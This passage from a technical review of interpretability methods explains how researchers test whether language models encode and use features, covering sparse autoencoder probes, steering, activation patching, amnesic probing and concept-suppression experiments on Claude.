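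They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, though its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't specify a language. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded across languages, so one can't tell from a latent's description alone whether it is abstract.

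Weak comparisons can make latents look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined latents from all the tokens in a text, instead of only the last one, the latents outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong alternative.

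Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published similar results in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute to train. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.

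At ICLR 2025, Makelov, Lange and Nanda went beyond classification and compared how well features control a model's answer. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". They knew which properties of the sentence mattered, such as the two names and their order, so they could build a dictionary with labelled directions for them. Sparse autoencoders found some interpretable features for the task, but their latents gave less control over the answer than this dictionary did. Some autoencoders also split a two-way property into many less interpretable pieces. The comparison is demanding because researchers rarely know a task's relevant properties in advance.

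### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues summarize the main defence in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone with labels for a concept can train a probe and has little reason to use an autoencoder, which is for finding concepts to label. On this view, the results on the 113 tasks are unsurprising, because each task began with a known concept.

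Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder latents to discover problems in two datasets. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed not to match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed were mislabelled. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that separated the two fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could tell them apart without detecting anything else about the writing. The researchers later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression too. The autoencoder's practical advantage was that its latents already had readable descriptions and could point to several separate patterns at once.

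Newer designs reduce some of the faults. JumpReLU autoencoders learned more consistent latents across runs than TopK ones while explaining almost as much variance, and Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But these improvements haven't clearly made latents more useful for classification. Across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

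Critics have also mistaken real features for faults. Training is supposed to make latents sparse, but some are dense, meaning that they fire on a large share of all tokens, and many researchers suspected that these were artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but few did. They also found functions for many of the dense latents, such as tracking a token's position in the text, marking its part of speech and adjusting how confident the model's prediction is. The dense latents therefore came mostly from the model, and not all of a model's features should be expected to be sparse.

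### Checks for a named feature

A reader should look for a comparison with a random model before accepting that a latent represents, say, legal disputes. For this comparison, the researcher trains the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of the model that keeps its learned token vectors but has random weights elsewhere. If the autoencoder trained on the copy also has a latent that fits the description, the original latent may only detect words such as "court" and "plaintiff". A paper that reports an average description score should also report it for the random copy.

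The latent should also reappear in a second run with different starting weights. Training a second autoencoder can take a lot of compute for a large model, but *Neighbor Crowding* offers a first test that takes less. It used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. This is good enough to identify doubtful latents, but not to confirm that any particular latent is stable. If the latent doesn't reappear in the second run, the next step is to check whether a group of latents in that run covers the same directions.

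The choice of test texts matters at least as much. For the legal latent, they should include a passage about tennis that uses the word "court", where the latent should stay inactive, and a dispute between neighbours described without legal vocabulary, where it should activate. They should also include a translation. Most published examples show only where a latent is most active, so they can't show how often it misses the concept.

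Finally, the researcher should label some of these texts and train a linear probe on the same activations, with random labels as a control for memorized words. If the probe finds legal disputes that the latent misses, the model represents more of the concept than the latent captures, possibly because of absorption or splitting. If neither works on new texts, the label probably doesn't match anything the model represents linearly at that layer.

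## Does the model act on the features it encodes?

A probe or latent can pass all of these checks even if no later layer uses the information it detects. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

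h′ = h + αd,

where d has length 1 and the researcher chooses the strength α. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often clamp a latent instead, which means holding it at a chosen value τ. If the latent's own value is z, clamping gives h′ = h + (τ − z)d. If adding a direction for French makes the model answer in French, later layers can respond to that direction. They may never do so on ordinary text, where the feature may be much weaker than α.

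Ablation subtracts whatever the activation has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

If setting the value along direction d to zero changes the output, the output depended on that value. But zero can be an unusual value. If the value is between 8 and 12 on all ordinary text, setting it to zero is a bigger change than any text would cause, so researchers often set it to its average instead. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the property that d represents, because it may also store that property elsewhere.

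Activation patching copies a value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves an activation from the first prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation matters for recalling the location. However, a whole activation contains many features, so to test one of them, the researcher copies only the part along its direction:

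h′ = h_B + (h_A · d − h_B · d)d,

where h_A is the saved activation and h_B the one being changed. Take the plurality direction from earlier, d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation (2, −1, 3) has a strength of 3.6 along it, and (−1, 4, 0.5) has a strength of −0.2. Patching the first with the value from the second subtracts 3.8d and gives (−0.28, −1, −0.04), whose strength is −0.2. If the model then prefers "is" to "are", a difference in strength that occurs between real texts was enough to change the verb. This is usually better evidence than steering with a strength that no text produces.

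### Planned rhymes and intermediate steps

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to imitate the model's MLPs. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the next token, and drew the most important connections as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by intervening on Haiku itself.

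One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" latents, the Texas latents barely changed.

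The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. The changed answer is also better evidence than the changes in other latents, because some of those changes had to match the graph. During each intervention, the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forced some effects on latents before that layer to match.

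The other well-known example is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made Haiku write a different line ending in "habit". This also affected earlier words, such as "like", which had set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the latents for both words and added one for "green", this affected the last word only if they did it at the line break.

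The researchers also added the "rabbit" and "green" latents in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". That line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the added latent overrode both the original plan and the rhyme scheme. This is good evidence that a planned word can shape a whole line, but not that the latent has this much influence when nobody adds it. One line that they list as a success ends in "timid hare", so the "rabbit" latent may represent the animal more than the word.

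A less famous example is better evidence that the model uses an abstract feature. One latent responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It fires on "36+59", but also just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The citation contains no written sum, but the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, and the sum of two numbers that end in 9 does end in 8.

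These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned a word, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for it. The experiments show that the model sometimes uses such features, but they don't measure how often.

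### Latents that predict wrong answers

Suppose a latent is more active when a model answers a question incorrectly. It might cause the error, or it might only respond to difficult questions. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tried to separate these possibilities using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, each in several formats and with the answers in different orders. For each prompt, they measured the margin

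m = logit of the correct letter − logit of the strongest wrong letter,

so an intervention that raises m favours the correct answer.

Classifiers that used up to 1,000 latents at the end of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an average AUROC of 0.715. To choose latents for interventions, the researchers first excluded those that depended strongly on the answer letter, the format, the order of the answers or the topic. They then estimated how much each remaining latent directly favoured one answer over the other:

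direct contribution = z d · (u_correct − u_wrong),

where z is the latent's strength, d is its direction, and the two vectors u are the output directions for the letters. A latent that detects difficult questions may predict errors well and still contribute nothing, because its direction points equally towards both answers.

The researchers tested 55 latents that passed this selection, one at a time. They set each latent to zero, to its average, or to one, two or four standard deviations above its usual value on that prompt. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen active latents.

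When the researchers intervened on the question or the answer options, the selected latents shifted the margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, compared with 0.146 for random latents. The selected latents corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. But across 41,280 tests, the selected latents made 35 wrong answers correct and 36 correct answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt, because the researchers tested each combination in five ways. At the end of the prompt, random latents shifted the margin more than selected ones.

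Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for finding latents linked to hallucinations. Its latents shifted the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than the others did, but they didn't correct errors detectably more often. Nearly all also failed the checks for dependence on format, letter or topic. A latent can therefore predict errors and strongly affect the logits without representing the reason for the errors.

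These results don't contradict the experiments on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of latents, often by large amounts, after tracing how a particular answer arose. The audit changed single latents in two small models, and an error may depend on many latents. Still, the audit is a better guide to what happens when someone assumes that a latent controls a behaviour because the two are correlated.

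### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For the other methods, a language model wrote examples of each concept.

To measure steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while steering it towards a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

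3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero. For detection, the prompting method had a language model read the text and rate whether the concept was present.

| Method in Wu and colleagues | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
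| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was almost the best method in this table for detection and the worst for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples made them much better at detection but no better at steering. Both results fit the earlier point that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it. Stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every steering method.

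Prompting controls the model best, but we can infer little from this about whether the model uses its features. A prompt changes the text, the model still computes the features itself, and developers train these models to follow instructions. The autoencoders' low scores may also be partly due to poor feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions often cover particular tokens and miss more abstract properties.

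In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation. They looked for latents whose activity matched the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rather than relying on published descriptions of the latents. They removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher.

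The result strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders, but it isn't directly comparable with AxBench's. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them. The scores for LoRA and the other simple methods came from the original concepts, so it is unclear whether latents would beat a difference of means on the new ones. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so better tuning is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

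A more direct test of whether the model uses these features is to remove the filter for effects on the output, which changed the scores only modestly. Latents that matched a topic well in users' posts therefore usually made the model write about it too. Matching a latent to a common topic seems to predict its effect much better than matching it to wrong answers, as in the multiple-choice audit.

### Large interventions

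A strong intervention can create an effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(0.5s − 4), where s is the strength of a feature that never exceeds 6 on ordinary text. The neuron is always inactive on such text, because the input to its ReLU is at most 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1. Steering the feature to 20 raises the neuron's activation to 6, and the output may change in a sensible way even though the model never uses this connection on ordinary text.

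Many striking demonstrations, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, set latents to large values. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. But the swap required about four times the strength the synonym latents had in the English prompt, and the researchers used six times. The success in three languages is good evidence that the latents are abstract, but it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

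To check this, the researcher should vary the strength and report the effect at each value, including values found in ordinary text. If the effect appears only far outside that range, the claim should be limited to what the model can do. The effect may also not grow steadily with strength. In the multiple-choice audit, the shift in the margin grew at every step from one to two to four standard deviations in only 51.8% of latent-prompt combinations, and in 46.6% with random latents.

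A control with random directions or latents is also necessary, because any large change can disrupt a model. The random change should be as large as the one being tested, and random latents should be active on the same text. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted statistically for the size of the intervention and other differences, the selected latents still had a larger effect than random ones at the answer options, but the difference at the question was no longer clear.

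### Patching a dormant pathway

Patching usually makes smaller changes, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can mislead too. A direction can combine two parts. The first varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but doesn't vary. Patching along the combined direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, these are (x, 0, x), and the output is

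0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies but has no effect, and the second has a large weight but is always zero. For an input of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Patching it along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the value from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch produces exactly the output expected for an input of 5, although this direction has no role in the network's ordinary computation.

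Ablation would also be misleading here. Removing the same direction from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. A better check is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. Replacing both the first and second numbers with those from the other input gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, patching the direction has probably activated a normally dormant pathway.

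Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would change which name the model gave the higher probability. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. The researchers argue that such directions probably exist in most MLP layers between components that pass a feature from one to another, and that it is implausible that all of these layers represent the feature.

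Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom later helped create AxBench, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that patching can have this effect, but they object to calling it an illusion. Real activations often vary in ways that the next weights ignore, so a direction the model uses can also have an ineffective part. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov's team had mainly measured how much the difference between the two names' logits changed.

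The reply also criticizes the test that Makelov's team used to identify misleading directions. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the next weights can read and checks whether patching still works. In the three-number network, the third number is the right place to patch, but keeping only the readable part of its direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. According to the reply, Makelov's team rescaled the readable part to length 1. With that change the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't separate good from bad directions in this network with or without rescaling.

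The criticism therefore weakens one test and some of the evidence from GPT-2, but not the reason for caution. Researchers who claim that a model uses a feature need to show that the pathway is active on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues did this for another direction, in GPT-2's residual stream, where they expect fewer misleading results. They chose the location using earlier knowledge of the circuit, then checked the direction's role with further experiments instead of relying only on the model's final answer.

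Such checks are especially important when a direction has been trained to produce the desired answer, because the training can exploit any pathway that produces it. The researcher should test the direction on new wording and confirm that it changes the intended property without changing others. For example, if a model has planned the word "rabbit", patching in "habit" at a strength seen in another poem should change the rhyme and the words that lead to it, while an equally large random change at the line break should not.

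## Does prediction get worse when a feature is removed?

Patching can show that a model uses grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are" in a particular set of sentences, but the model may predict ordinary text just as well without that feature. To test this, researchers remove the feature from the activations and measure how much worse the predictions get. The main difficulty is removing one property from the activations without damaging the other information in them.

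### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested six properties in BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They changed the activations that feed BERT's output layer so that linear probes could no longer detect a property, then counted how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Removing one probe's direction is rarely enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often recover it from what remains. The researchers therefore used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, subtracted each activation's component along the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until a new probe scored at most one percentage point above always guessing the most common label.

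Suppose that singular and plural activations differ on average by (2, 0, 0). A trained probe might use the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), because the second entry helps cancel noise. Subtracting that direction leaves an average difference of (1.28, −0.96, 0), so a second probe can still distinguish singular from plural using (0.8, −0.6, 0). Subtracting this direction as well removes the difference completely. But the first two entries of every activation are now zero, so any other information in the second entry is also lost.

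The damage grows with the number of labels because the probe has one direction per label. Elazar and colleagues used 41 dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Erasing them took 18 rounds and removed 738 directions, while BERT's activations have only 768 entries.

Two controls help separate the effect of losing the property from this general damage. The first removes the same number of random directions. If that harms prediction as much as erasing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT used the property. The second restores the property. The researchers attached the correct label, represented as a list of 32 numbers, to each erased activation and retrained the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

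Before any change, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The last three columns show its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Property erased | Random directions removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
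| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The results for coarse parts of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) and for named entities, such as people and organizations, are fairly convincing. For both, erasing the property lowered accuracy much more than removing random directions did, and adding it back restored accuracy. Some recovered scores exceed 94% because the extra training and labels help by themselves. When the researchers added the labels to intact activations, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points.

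Removing dependency labels produced the largest drop in accuracy but the weakest evidence that prediction needs the removed property. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the labels. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%, which means the erasure had also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties that matter for predicting words, but this comparison gives little support for that.

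Removing information about where phrases start did not make BERT's predictions worse, although a probe could read that information with 85% accuracy beforehand. The researchers suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why it scored 94%. During training, it has to predict words that are hidden (masked). When the researchers repeated the tests with masked words, the unmodified model scored about 57%. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered this to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. Erasing named entities lowered it to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% for random directions. Erasing phrase ends now did slightly more harm than erasing random directions (56.2% against 57.3%), so BERT may need them a little when it predicts a masked word.

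For dependency labels, both figures were 4.67%. The procedure had removed 820 directions, more than the number of entries in each activation vector, so neither version left the output layer any information about the text. Because the output layer could only make the same prediction everywhere, the comparison can't show whether BERT needs dependency labels.

Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much erasing that property harms prediction. But they tested only six properties, so only a nearly perfect correlation would have been statistically significant. The individual cases are more informative. The probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 points and the probe for named entities by only 7, but of these two properties, only erasing named entities clearly harmed prediction.

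*Probing via Prompting* reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current models do. For each of five properties, the study removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that were most useful for labelling that property. The loss on Wikipedia text rose from 3.42 to between 7.04 and 7.64, while removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94. Removing the heads for named entities raised the loss most, although the probes were most accurate for parts of speech. But even with random heads removed, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 3% for the intact model. The test therefore ranks the properties by differences in loss among models that barely work.

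### Erasing a property with less damage

Two newer methods avoid most of the general damage. Mean projection removes the directions along which the labels' average activations differ. In the example above, that is only (1, 0, 0), so the second entry keeps its information. Once the averages are equal, a trained linear probe can do no better than making the same guess for every activation. LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues, also makes the averages equal, but uses the linear edit that changes the activations least.

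*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT tests with all three methods. Iterative projection removed 779 directions to erase dependency labels, while the newer methods removed 41. The table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words after erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed.

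| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the repeated study, random removal did more harm than erasure by iterative projection for two of the three properties. One was fine part of speech, which had seemed clearly important in the original study. Erasing it took 765 directions instead of the original 585, so both erasure and random removal left almost nothing of the activation.

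With the newer methods, removing random directions had almost no effect on prediction, so the harm must come mainly from the specific directions those methods erased. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to nearly 97% for every property. These results are better evidence than the original study's that BERT's output layer uses all three properties, including dependency labels.

However, the effects are much smaller than they first appeared. Erasing dependency labels lowers prediction performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and erasing coarse parts of speech lowers it by 4 to 7 instead of 32. The exact size is still uncertain. Probes recovered the properties about equally poorly after mean projection and LEACE, but mean projection lowered performance by up to twice as much, and some of that drop probably still comes from damage to other information.

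Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the results for coarse parts of speech by type of word. Both newer methods lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 88% to about 21%, but didn't lower it on verbs. This makes sense, because knowing a word's part of speech leaves only a few candidates if it is a determiner but thousands if it is a verb. Some categories seem to have contained only a handful of words, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

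The replication didn't cover named entities or phrase boundaries, so the claim that BERT's output layer doesn't need phrase boundaries still depends on the older method. In this case, though, that method removed few directions and did little general damage.

### Suppressing concepts in Claude

BERT is tiny by current standards, and these tests required someone to choose and label each property. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported a broader removal on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the Jacobian lens, which finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later. At each position, over a band of layers, it removed the part of the activation along each of the ten most active word directions.

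Removing a feature could harm predictions simply by blocking the next word, so the researchers left alone any word that was among the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens. They tested light, medium and heavy removal, which differed in the range of layers affected. As a control, they also removed random directions over the medium range.

The suppression harmed some predictions much more than others. One test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The unmodified model answered nearly all of them correctly, but under heavy suppression its accuracy fell almost to zero. On documents like those used in training, the suppression changed most next-token predictions much less. Where it did change them, the model usually continued fluently but lost information it had inferred from context, such as the subject of a clinical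 paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The researchers then tried fourteen tasks:

- Five were almost unaffected even by heavy suppression: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).
- Seven fell well below the level of the unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: multi-step questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, and decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.
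- The other two used the same school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

The mathematics problems best support the claim that the suppressed directions carry internal reasoning. The problems are the same whether or not the model writes down its intermediate results, but when it does, it doesn't have to hold as many of them in its activations.

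The contrast between the other tasks is harder to interpret. In all five unaffected tasks, the model can choose from a few options or copy the answer from the text, whereas in the seven where performance fell, it has to produce the answer itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on these directions. But performance fell on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The format of the answer may therefore matter as much as the amount of reasoning.

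The protection also covers only likely next tokens. In a sonnet or a translation, the ten suppressed words could include some that the model would have written a few tokens later, so part of the harm to long answers might come from blocking those words in advance rather than from disrupting the model's reasoning.

More targeted experiments avoid some of these problems. In one, researchers gave the model eight passages that didn't name their own language, and swapped the lens direction for each passage's language with the direction for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Although the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, the feature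 was necessary for only some of them.

The model clearly still needed information about the language to continue the text, so it must have got this from somewhere other than the direction the researchers swapped. In a similar experiment on eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, changing the numbers in the lens changed the model's answer when it had to state the length of a line, but did not change where it broke the next line.

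The researchers also tested how much of a concept's effect depends on the part the lens can detect. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, they found a direction for the intermediate concept by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part made of lens directions, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another concept's lens part changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original values, the answer changed in only 6% of cases.

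### What the outside commentators doubted

Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment on the study and published their replies. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda accepts that the model has some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. But he expects the lens's errors to matter more when researchers intervene on the model than when they only read the lens's words. The lens's directions match the model's concepts imperfectly, so removing a direction removes only a fraction of the concept. Using a stronger intervention to compensate also increases the effect of the error in the direction, which can disrupt other things.

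After a feature is suppressed, a model may still perform a task because enough of the relevant concept remains, or it may fail because the suppression damaged something unrelated. Either result is therefore weaker evidence about whether the task needs the concept. Comparing with random directions only partly solves the second problem, because a direction that is nearly right may overlap with far more of what the model is using than a random one does.

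Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long also object that the lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, while the model's concepts probably don't match this list. The model might have a single concept for dogs where the vocabulary has several tokens, and a concept for sheepdogs where it has none. They warn that if the lens misses much of the model's real working memory, or includes directions that don't belong to it, experiments on the whole set of directions will give distorted results. If the model could still do a task after suppression, that would show only that the task doesn't depend on the part of working memory the lens found.

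Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the study's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The experiments on multilingual concepts worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic didn't, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. His list of experiments doesn't include the suppression tests on fourteen tasks, so the central result about what survives suppression still comes only from Anthropic.

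Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a further test that is closer to ordinary prediction. The model is given sequences in which the first word determines the last, so a sequence that begins with "violin" might always end with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the directions made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. If this holds up, the model needs those directions to carry some information across the words in between, even when it only has to predict the next word.

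### Keeping only the recovered features

Researchers can also remove everything except the features they have found. They replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the loss on ordinary text rises. If it barely rises, the features capture nearly everything in those activations that the model needs to predict the text.

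The size of the rise in loss is easy to misjudge. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.1 with the reconstructions, and 10 when the researcher sets the activations to zero. The reconstructions recover (10 − 2.1) / (10 − 2.0), or about 99%, of the loss. Setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions can score well by comparison.

Gao and colleagues used a more demanding comparison in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss was about that expected of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Because loss falls slowly as computing power grows, this is a small change in loss but a large drop in the model's quality. Even an autoencoder this large left out information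 that GPT-4 used.

The information a dictionary misses can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 dictionaries, the variance explained was a poor guide to how well the model predicted text. In the suppression experiments on Claude, answering multi-step questions depended on lens directions that make up at most a tenth of the variance. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss much of what the model needs for such questions.

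A small rise in loss when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's activations doesn't show that the model depends on any particular latent, because the test keeps the whole dictionary. To test one latent, a researcher can compare the loss with the full reconstruction to the loss with that latent removed from it. Both versions contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference in loss comes from removing the latent.

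### When removal makes no difference

If the loss doesn't rise after researchers erase a property, the model may still need it. One reason is that all the erasure methods above remove only what a linear probe can read. Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "plural", while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "singular", and all four are equally common. The average is (0, 0) for both labels, so mean projection and LEACE would change nothing. But two neurons in the next layer could compute

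ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b),

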